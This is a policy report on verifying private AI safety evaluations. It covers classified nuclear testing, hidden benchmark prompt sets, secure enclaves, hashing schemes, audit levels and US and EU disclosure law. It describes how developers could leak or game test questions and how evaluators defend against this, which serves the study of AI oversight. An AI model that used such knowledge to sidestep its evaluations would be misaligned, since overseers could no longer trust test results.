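Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA tests Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks, in part by running them in a classified environment. According to Anthropic's model report for Claude Opus 4, the company does no nuclear tests of its own and doesn't publish NNSA's results. NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level measures and guidance.

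Outsiders can't see the questions, the scores, the threshold for concern or the number of tests. They have to trust that NNSA asked the right questions and got the best performance out of the model, and that Anthropic acted on the advice. Anthropic doesn't see the details either, so it has to take some of this on trust. If NNSA warned that a model was too helpful, Anthropic would have to decide what to change without knowing exactly what the model had got right.

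The main public product of this work is a filter that picks out worrying conversations about nuclear subjects. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, and Anthropic wrote artificial conversations to test whether the filter could tell weapons work from nuclear energy, medicine or policy. In 2025 the company reported about 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. A chemistry student or a reactor engineer would notice if the filter kept blocking ordinary questions, but they would have no way to notice the dangerous requests it missed.

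STREAM would allow almost all this secrecy if NNSA published its own attestation. The agency could name the model, give the testing dates, and say whether the developer followed its recommendations, all without revealing anything about weapons. Even a vague statement would put the agency's reputation behind the result.

### AILuminate's three sets of prompts

MLCommons, a consortium that sets AI benchmarks and includes AI developers among its members, runs a safeguard test called AILuminate. MLCommons is closer to an industry standards body than to a government. The first full version of the test, from December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, one of which is weapons that kill indiscriminately, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

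MLCommons divides the prompts into about 12,000 practice prompts and about 12,000 official prompts. Developers can use the practice prompts to see what the test is like and find faults in their systems. MLCommons keeps the official prompts hidden and uses them for the published grades. It also has a reserve set that it has never shown to any model, to use as a holdout if it suspects a leak.

The official set is far larger than any of the biology tests described so far, and a safeguard test needs to be large because the failures it is meant to detect may be rare. A model earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break the rules, which means fewer than 12 out of 12,000. With 250 prompts, MLCommons couldn't tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, because it would expect about one failure or none in either case.

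Even a test with 12,000 prompts has only about 1,000 for each hazard. A model could give 11 bad answers, all about weapons, and still earn the top overall grade, so readers assessing weapons risk need the grade for that hazard.

AI models mark the responses, and their mistakes also matter when failure rates are so low. If they wrongly marked 1% of safe responses as unsafe, a perfect model would appear to fail about 120 times. MLCommons bases most of its grades on a comparison with reference models, which helps because the marking mistakes affect those models too. This doesn't help with the top grade, which depends on an absolute rate.

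Official testing of a closed model still sends the hidden prompts to its developer. Researchers have tested secure enclaves that could prevent this, using AILuminate in the trial. A leak check would also expose the reserve set to the developer.

### Two precedents from NIST

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000. Participating companies write their software to fit a standard interface and send NIST the compiled program. NIST runs each program on its own computers with photographs that the companies never see, from sources such as visa applications and police records. It then publishes each program's error rates under the company's name.

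A face recognition program can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two photographs of the same person. A company can reduce either error by accepting more of the other, so NIST fixes the rate of false matches and compares how often each program misses a true match. This prevents a company from looking better by choosing a convenient setting.

NIST also publishes findings that vendors would prefer to keep private. In 2019 it tested 189 programs from 99 developers for differences between demographic groups, using about 18 million photographs. With many of the programs, false matches were between 10 and 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Buyers could look up the program they were considering, and nobody had to rely on the vendors' own tests.

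Much of this would work for AI models. NIST could test every model with the same computing budget and the same rule for counting refusals, then publish the results on a fixed schedule. NIST already limits how often a company can submit face recognition software, which reduces overfitting from repeated testing. It also seems to be moving toward testing AI models this way. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data.

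Sending in the program is the hardest part of NIST's approach to copy, because developers of closed models rarely hand over their weights. Classified testing may be an exception, since if a model runs on a government network that its developer's ordinary servers can't reach, the questions should stay with the government, much as the photographs stay with NIST.

A public body testing biology would also lack the reliable answers that NIST has for face recognition. A government that issues visas collects millions of photographs and knows who is in them, but it would have to pay virologists to write each biology question, and some of their answers would be wrong. Publishing results that name the models is also riskier than it is for face recognition, where a table of errors is of little use to an attacker, because a table of the models most skilled in virology could show an attacker which one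 to use.

NIST protected its test of DNA-screening software by initially withholding the labels from the companies that make the software. It put together a set of genetic sequences based on federal screening recommendations, replaced their names with numbers, and sent the file to the companies, which could test their tools and comment on whether the set was useful. NIST (2025) then published the sequences along with a separate file that gives the label and a fuller description of each one.

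Numbers are weak protection, because a company could probably identify many of the sequences by searching a database. But the test was meant to check a basic standard and gather feedback, so the companies would have gained little by cheating. Publishing the labels also lets anyone challenge NIST's judgement about a sequence, which outsiders can't do with VCT.

SecureBio already does something like the first half of this by withholding its answer keys from developers. Publishing the questions afterwards would suit only those that are safe to release.

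| Test | Who holds the questions | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's chemistry and biology tests | AISI | Aggregated trends and expert baselines |
| CAISI's biology tests of GPT-5.5 | CAISI and its government partners | OpenAI's one-sentence result |
| NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude | NNSA | No results |
| AILuminate, official test | MLCommons | A grade for each model |
| NIST face recognition tests | NIST | Error rates for each named vendor |
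| NIST DNA-screening test | Software makers at first, now anyone | The full set with labels |

### Political pressure

A government tester answers to politicians, who can stop it from publishing. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing internally.

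The centre was still not publishing in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it had no permanent director and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials made the second claim anonymously. The centre's leadership had already changed several times that year. One director started in April and lost the job within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, as The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* recounts.

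Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, though the story contains no example of this. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the UK institute's.

More money would pay for better tests, but it wouldn't answer the critics if the results stayed secret. NIST's face recognition programme suggests a better approach, which is to publish the same figures for every vendor so that people would notice if any were missing. CAISI had no such routine for biology, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a pause in its reports concealed a result, good or bad.

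### Dependence on voluntary access

Both governments test models because developers agree to it, and Britain's access also depends on the US government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US officials had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a set of US organisations. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

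The restriction didn't last. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) then relayed a Telegraph report that the White House had withdrawn its request. AISI can fairly say that its relationships with developers survived the dispute, but Narayan warned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

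A public institute that can lose access to a developer's models has some of the same incentives as a contractor that can lose a client. It may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result just before the next model is due. Public funding removes only part of that pressure unless a law guarantees access.

Voluntary access can also be too short. The executive order of 2026 provides for companies to share models with the US government up to 30 days before wider release, reportedly down from 90 in an earlier draft. Thirty days is enough to test a model on several hundred questions, but Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks. A government that wants to know whether a model helps novices do laboratory work would usually get its answer after the release.

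### How much could governments publish?

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release the document or the measures it uses, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September. Secrecy about particular weapons scenarios is easy to justify, but it is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how the government decides that a model has passed.

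Canada's AI safety institute has argued for a narrower kind of secrecy, "selective disclosure", which AISI summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An evaluator would disclose a test's purpose and method and withhold only sensitive details, such as chemical and biological datasets or successful jailbreaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI systems' high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" rather than verifiable evidence.

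Even a nuclear weapons laboratory can publish some of this work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which belongs to NNSA. The study examined how much AI helps people with practical biology, which is close to what AISI's internal studies examine.

CAISI could follow that example for GPT-5.5 without describing any scenario. It could publish the number of scenarios, the qualifications of the people who marked the answers, and the size of the difference from GPT-5, with a margin of error. If even the size of the difference were too sensitive to publish, CAISI could state in its own name whether OpenAI's one-sentence summary is accurate.

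## Can a result be checked without revealing the questions?

To rely on a score from a private test, a reader has to accept four claims:

- The evaluator fixed the questions, answer key and marking rules before the test.
- The evaluator tested the model that the published report names.
- The developer did not see the questions.
- The questions and answers are sound.

Readers now take most of these claims on trust, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. For example, FrontierMath's problems were mostly secret but often contained errors. No method in use today can support all four claims, so readers need to know which ones a given method covers.

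### Publishing a hash of the test

The easiest method uses a cryptographic hash function to show that nobody changed the test after the owner finalized it. The function turns a file of any size into a short code, such as the 64 characters that the widely used SHA-256 function produces. Changing one comma gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to make a second file with the same code.

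Before the test, the owner publishes the file's hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps the file secret. Anyone who sees the file later can calculate its hash and check that it matches the published one. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), which describes a private benchmarking system built at Microsoft Research, compares this kind of commitment to a locked box. The owner hands over the box, can't change what is inside, and can provide the key later.

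With a single hash for the whole test, only someone who sees every question can do the check. An owner can avoid this by publishing a separate hash for each question:

$$h_i = H(r_i, x_i, k_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $x_i$ is the question, $k_i$ is its answer key and $r_i$ is a long random number that the owner stores with the question. The owner can then reveal question 17 and keep the others secret.

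Without the random number, a developer that had logged a question during testing could find its answer key by hashing the question with each possible key until one matched the published code. A ten-statement question on VCT has only 1,024 possible keys, so finding the keys to all 322 questions would take at most about 330,000 attempts, which a laptop could make in about a second. Including a long random number in each hash makes this search impractical.

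Hashes would also reduce some of the confusion over test versions. Reflection and OpenAI, for example, have reported virology scores on SecureBio sets of different sizes. If developers printed the test's hash next to each score, readers would know which scores came from identical tests. A separate hash for each question would also show how many questions two versions share, as long as the owner kept the same random number for each unchanged question.

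The hash should cover the questions, the marking rules and the threshold for concern. Otherwise, an evaluator could decide how to count refusals after seeing the results. The owner should also publish all its hashes in one place, because an owner who quietly committed to ten versions of a test could later reveal whichever one suited them.

A hash doesn't prove that a test is good, since any file can be hashed. It also doesn't prove that the evaluator used the file. Rajore and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could show auditors a good set of questions and test the model on a poor one.

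### Letting outsiders read a sample

Outsiders can judge the quality of a test by reading some of its questions, if someone other than the owner chooses which ones. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the owner first commit to every item, so that none can be changed later without detection. An auditor then picks items at random, and the owner reveals them. The commitment has to come first because an owner who knew the auditor's choice in advance could prepare a few good questions.

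If a share $e$ of the items is faulty and the auditor reads $k$ of them, the chance that the auditor finds no fault is about

$$(1-e)^k$$

Rajore and colleagues give the example of an auditor who reads 100 items and finds them all sound. If 5% of the test's items were faulty, this would happen only about 0.6% of the time. On a test the size of VCT, though, 100 items is nearly a third of the questions. Reading 20 would reveal far fewer questions, but a test with 10% faulty items would still pass 12% of the time.

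A pass mark of zero faults is also too strict for a test of specialist knowledge. If 3% of VCT's answer keys were wrong, a very low rate compared with other audited benchmarks, an auditor who read 60 questions would still have an 84% chance of finding at least one fault. Publishing the number of faults would be more useful. For instance, eight faults in 60 questions would suggest that between 7% and 24% of all the keys are wrong, and readers could adjust the score accordingly.

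The owner can publish the sample or show it only to auditors who agree to keep it secret. Publishing lets anybody judge the questions but makes them useless for later tests. In biology, the owner would also want to remove any hazardous questions first. The sample would then no longer be random, and readers could learn little from it about the questions that matter most. A fairer arrangement is for cleared specialists to read the whole random sample and for the owner to publish the safe part.

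An owner can also release questions after retiring them, as the creators of the arithmetic test GSM1k promised to do. If the owner published hashes at the start, readers can confirm that the retired questions are the ones the models answered. The owner gives up little, since it no longer needs the questions, but a developer may have released several more models before readers can check. The owner could also choose to retire and publish only its best questions, so this choice should be random too.

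None of these methods shows which model the evaluator tested or whether the model's developer kept a copy of the questions. To establish either, somebody has to control the computer that runs the test.

### How a secure enclave works

With a secure enclave, the evaluator doesn't have to show the developer the questions, and the developer doesn't have to hand over its weights. The questions and the weights both go into a protected part of a computer, whose contents not even the machine's operator can read. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe works roughly as follows:

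1. One party rents a machine with an enclave, usually from a cloud provider, and starts it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. These hashes are called measurements, and together they identify all the software that is running.
3. The chip signs the measurements with a secret key that depends on numbers burned into it at the factory. This signed report is a remote attestation. Each party checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the report is new, and that the measurements match the software it agreed to.
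4. The evaluator uploads the questions and the developer uploads the model. Each uses an encrypted connection that only this enclave can open.
5. Each party reads the other's code, and nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down. The key that encrypted its memory disappears, so any data left behind is unreadable.

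The parties should agree that only summary results will come out, because a list of individual answers could reveal the questions to the developer.

A developer may not want an evaluator to read the code that runs its model, which makes that code awkward to approve. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

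A measurement is also meaningless unless people know which software it belongs to. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same program and therefore the same hash. An evaluator can compile the code or rely on someone else who has.

Everyone still has to trust the chip maker, because the enclave's lowest layers of software are closed. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to work together to break the protection, and that this is unlikely. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists several kinds of technical flaws that researchers have found in enclaves, including side channels, which leak information through the hardware's behaviour. With attestation, a user can refuse to send data to an enclave running a version with a known flaw.

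Enclaves mainly support the claim that the developer did not see the questions. If the owner publishes a hash of the questions beforehand, software inside the enclave can also check that the uploaded questions match it. Rajore and colleagues note that this is simpler than proving the match by cryptography alone. If the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights beforehand, the software could check the weights in the same way.

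An enclave would also help detect leaks, because a dataset's owner could compare a closed model's scores on the main set and the holdout without showing the holdout to the developer.

### From five questions to a Google model

Rajore and colleagues tested whether enclaves were fast enough. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on a machine with an NVIDIA H100 chip, with and without the chip's confidential mode. Each sample took about 1% longer in confidential mode. Much smaller models slowed down more, by up to about 18%, but still finished each sample in a few thousandths of a second.

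Later in 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried the method with staff from the UK's AI institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither the institute nor Anthropic supplied anything secret. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's questions.

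The process took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the test, even though it had only five questions and used a familiar model, GPT-2. The researcher running the test could also see GPT-2's full architecture, whereas developers usually keep the architecture of their leading models secret.

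*Attestable Audits* describes another prototype, which ran Llama 3.1 in an enclave and put the signed results in a public registry. In the OpenMined pilot, only the participants needed to be convinced, but a public registry lets an outsider check the signature on a score too.

The first trial in which both sides had real secrets took place in 2026. Google announced it on 27 August in a post by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google does not publish. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on prompts from AILuminate's unused reserve set, which covered hazards such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in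 Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. The model ran on a single H100 chip in Google's cloud, and OpenMined's PySyft software handled the uploads and approvals.

In AVERI's test, the model's responses left the enclave and AVERI's staff decrypted and marked them, according to the text of Trask and colleagues' paper, although a diagram in the paper shows only aggregate results going to the evaluator. Having staff mark the responses is sensible on a safeguard test, where judging a response can take some care. On a dangerous-capability test, the same procedure would have left AVERI with a file of hazardous questions, answers and marks to protect.

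The paper, Google's announcement and OpenMined's account report no scores. Trask and colleagues don't state how many prompts AVERI used, and they give the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. The trial showed that several organisations could agree on the procedure and complete it, but it provided no public evidence about how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is.

AVERI could also have tested whether the enclave affects a model's answers by running some of AILuminate's practice prompts both in the enclave and through Google's ordinary service, then publishing the two scores. Developers already have those prompts, so the test would not have shown them any new questions.

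### What the trial left to trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the protection. The first is in the code that runs Gemini, which includes Google's proprietary functions. Replacing them all with open ones was too big an engineering task, so AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect all the code or limit it to an approved list. This is a serious weakness because the method depends on knowing that the developer's code can't copy the questions and send them out.

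The enclave's operating system had a similar problem. Its source code is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because Google adds private signing keys when it makes them. An evaluator can compare the measurement with the value Google publishes, but can't derive that value independently.

Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. In the 2024 pilot, Microsoft and NVIDIA did the verification, and neither had built the model under test.

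Together, these gaps weaken the argument that the cloud provider is unlikely to conspire against the evaluator. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer. Intel and NVIDIA made the protected hardware, so Google did not control everything, but an evaluator who distrusted Google would have had good reason to object. Running the test on another company's cloud would be a clear improvement, if Google were willing to send its weights there.

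Google also supplied many of the people who assessed the trial. It is listed as an affiliation by 15 of the paper's 30 authors, and the others belong to organisations that took part. Their account may still be accurate, and they reported the gaps themselves. But no outsider has yet published an attempt to break the arrangement, and such a test would be better evidence than a description of how it should work.

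Even with these gaps, the trial offered more protection than sending the prompts through Google's normal service. Prompts that never reach the ordinary logs can't end up in training data by accident, which is probably how most leaks would happen. The trial is much less convincing as protection against a developer determined to cheat.

The paper also doesn't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to the public, so AVERI apparently had to take Google's word for this. A hash would show that two tests used the same weights. But to confirm that the public product uses those weights too, Google would have to run the product in an enclave as well, or an auditor would have to inspect Google's servers.

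Larger models will be harder to test. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 1,000 gigabytes for its weights, at one byte each, so it would need at least 13 chips like the one in the trial. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could then leak information about the model. AI agents are also harder to test, because an agent that searches the web or orders a computation elsewhere has to send data out of the enclave, which the enclave is meant to prevent. Enclaves are better suited to written questions like VCT's and to tasks whose software can all run inside.

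The technique is already starting to be used in medicine, where patient records need similar protection. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that hospitals' data can now be used to test medical AI without exposing the data or the model's code. Wider adoption should make the software easier to use, but Trask and colleagues see legal agreements and code review, not computing power, as the main obstacle.

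### Who can vouch for the questions?

An enclave will run a test even if its answer key is wrong. Rajore and colleagues suggest running an automated audit inside the enclave, which could report only a pass or a fail. The audit could count the questions, look for duplicates or have an AI model flag doubtful answers. The owner could use a closed model for this without showing the questions to the model's developer. But the model can also be wrong about virology, and if its answer differs from the key, only a specialist who reads the question and the key can settle which is right.

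Reading the questions is also the only way to judge whether they are relevant to the danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative much beyond the specific test settings. A biologist who reads a question can at least see whether it resembles a problem an attacker would face.

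Independent reviewers must keep the questions secret but be free to publish their conclusions. STREAM's attestation rule allows this, but readers need to know how much the reviewers could see.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a whole company. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says. The costs in the table are rough estimates, and the last column gives the authors' view in January 2026.

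| Level | What the auditor gets | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of a model, and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of deeper access, with internal documents, some training logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to models, training data and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
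| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of the hardware, designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

SecureBio's week-long test of GPT-5.5 was shorter than an AAL-1 audit but gave the testers nearly the same access to the model. At AAL-1, auditors accept most company statements without checking them and can't detect intentional concealment.

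AAL-2 would add two checks that matter for private tests. Auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations to confirm that it ran them as described, which could expose a developer that reported only favourable results. They would also check whether the public model is the one they audited by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' output, as an alternative to hashing the weights.

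At AAL-3, an auditor with all the training data could search it for a private test's questions, if the test's owner supplied them. The search would miss paraphrases, but it would give outsiders better evidence than the developer's word about whether the model was trained on the questions.

None of the methods that Brundage and colleagues list for the four levels involves checking a test's answer key. An auditor with complete access to a company could confirm that it ran VCT correctly on the right model without noticing that a tenth of the key's answers were wrong. The test's owner has to arrange for different experts to check the key separately.

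In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. Any of the four levels would fit that description. A brief review of company documents might fit it too, but readers would learn little from it about a private test.

### Replacing trusted hardware with mathematics

Cryptography can protect a test without an enclave. In secure multi-party computation, the developer and the evaluator each keep their own data and exchange encrypted messages to calculate the score together, and neither learns anything else. Rajore and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives, using Llama 2 and 5,153 short samples.

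| Arrangement | Time per sample | Data transferred in total |
|---|---|---|
| Third party that both sides trust | 0.053 seconds | 26 GB |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | About 199,000 GB |

Multi-party computation was about 230 times slower and transferred 39 gigabytes per sample. Rajore and colleagues call this overhead tractable, which is fair for a small model and short texts. The overhead looks prohibitive for a leading model, which may have over a hundred times as many parameters and write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. The efficient versions also assume that both sides follow the procedure honestly and that the evaluator knows the model's architecture.

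A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. In principle, an evaluator could use one to prove that a model with a particular hash scored 52% on a set of questions with a particular hash. Readers could check the proof without seeing the questions or the model's weights, and without trusting any hardware.

However, a zero-knowledge proof alone would not keep the questions from the developer, because whoever produces it normally needs both the questions and the model's weights. Rajore and colleagues propose calculating the score by multi-party computation and having the owner of the questions add a zero-knowledge proof that it used the ones it had committed to. They do not report the proof's overhead, which would add to the figures above. For now, enclaves are more practical for large models.

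The table below compares the methods on each of the four claims. An owner can combine methods, and the cheapest useful combination is probably hashing each question and having outside specialists read a random sample in confidence.

| Method | Test fixed in advance | Stated model tested | Developer did not see questions | Questions are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash published in advance | Yes, once somebody checks the file | No | No | No |
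| Random sample read by specialists | Only with hashes | No | No | Yes, within a margin of error |
| Retired questions published later | Only with hashes | No | No | Yes, but late and only for safe questions |
| Secure enclave | Yes, with hashes | Yes, if the developer also commits to its weights | Yes, if evaluators can inspect all the code | No |
| Company audit at AAL-2 | Partly, from documents and logs | Yes, by comparing outputs | Partly, from samples of training data | No, unless specialists also read the questions |
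| Multi-party computation | Only with an added proof | Only with an added proof | Yes | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, with hashes | Yes, if the developer commits to its weights | No | No |

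## What must developers disclose by law?

None of the main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States requires a developer to publish its test questions or let outsiders check its scores. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their tests. The European Union relies less on publication and gives its regulator access to unpublished details.

### California and New York

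The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses much of the same wording. Both cover companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, but the rules about test results apply only to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The others need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports.

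When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries, in its model report or elsewhere, of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Neither law defines a summary, so a developer could probably leave out the number of questions, the human baseline and how it counted refusals. California encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match industry best practice, which might mean a standard such as STREAM.

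A developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

These redaction rules have little effect on private tests, because a developer that writes a short summary has nothing to redact. Suppose a developer's model report states only that the model scored below the company's threshold on an unpublished virology test. Because the report never included the questions, the score or the threshold, the developer does not have to explain why they are missing, and the five-year rule does not require it to keep them.

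Neither law gives state officials an express right to read the unredacted version. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but a test of whether customers could misuse a model mainly concerns the risks of releasing it. An alarming score also would not count as a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report, because that term mostly covers actual harm. The state may therefore receive only what the public receives about a biology test that supports a public release. An attorney general who suspected a violation could probably demand more under general investigative powers.

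In California, an employee could also tell the attorney general. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law. A company biologist who knew that a published summary misrepresented a test could report it this way, but a freelance question writer might not count as an employee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that New York's law has no whistleblower protection.

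Both states also exclude risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". A developer could argue that its model only repeats what virologists have already published, and leave the test out of its risk assessment. That argument would be weak for a test like VCT, whose questions are hard to answer with a web search, but the developer would still decide, at least at first, whether the exclusion applies.

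### The duty that New York dropped

An earlier version of the RAISE Act had stronger requirements for private tests. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the 2025 bill, which would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The attorney general could also have seen the company's unredacted safety protocol on request.

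The final text repealed and replaced that version and contains neither duty. New York adopted it on 27 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It also omits the outside audit found in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The lost record-keeping duty would have suited private tests well. A developer could have kept the questions secret while storing the model version, prompts, settings and marking rules, so that an expert could rerun the test if somebody challenged the score two years later. The duty would have worked less well for a test that SecureBio runs itself, because SecureBio withholds the answer key and the developer could not have stored it.

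New York could restore some of this without a new law. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and that office may consider further reporting or publication requirements. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a LessWrong post, expresses doubt that the New York office has the necessary expertise and argues that the act leaves the use of outside assessors almost entirely to developers. The act's text supports the second point, because it requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk but sets no minimum.

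### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The rules on summaries and redactions resemble California's, except that the summaries must be machine-readable.

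The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are sensible for hazardous questions, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare several hundred answers with the answer key.

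Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still apply the permitted redactions. Yet the act exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislature seems to have expected that they might sometimes obtain one.

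The audit covers compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. A framework is the document in which a developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and all three states fine large developers that violate their own frameworks. An auditor could therefore check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and applied its own threshold. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a test's answer key is right. The audit firm must have access to experts in the safety of advanced models, but it isn't required to have a virologist.

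The rules on payment are stricter than those for most current testing. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an organisation such as SecureBio, which licenses its tests to developers, could also audit those developers.

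### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for "systemic risk", which includes help with biological and chemical weapons. Developers must record the tests and results and give these records to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive. The act does not itself require developers to publish the results.

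The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detailed rules. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release. It may redact the office's copy only where national security law requires it, an exception that could cover classified tests like those NNSA runs on Claude. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. On a question-and-answer test, the inputs are the questions, so European officials should routinely see some private items. No state official in California, New York or Illinois has a similar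 right.

The public gets much less. A signatory must publish a summary of its report, with a high-level description of the results, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. It does not have to publish a summary if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one it has fully assessed.

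The code also has rules on the quality of tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that tests must show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. That means a score should not result from flaws in the test's design, should be informative about the world outside the test, and should come out the same if somebody repeats the test. A private test can meet all three requirements, but only people with access can confirm that it does. External validity would be the hardest to show for a virology test, since the novices in Active Site's trial gained so little from models that had scored well on VCT.

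Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. The first again covers models at least as safe as an earlier one. The second covers developers that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and didn't find one. Few organisations can test for biological risk, so developers might use the second exception more often in biology than in other fields.

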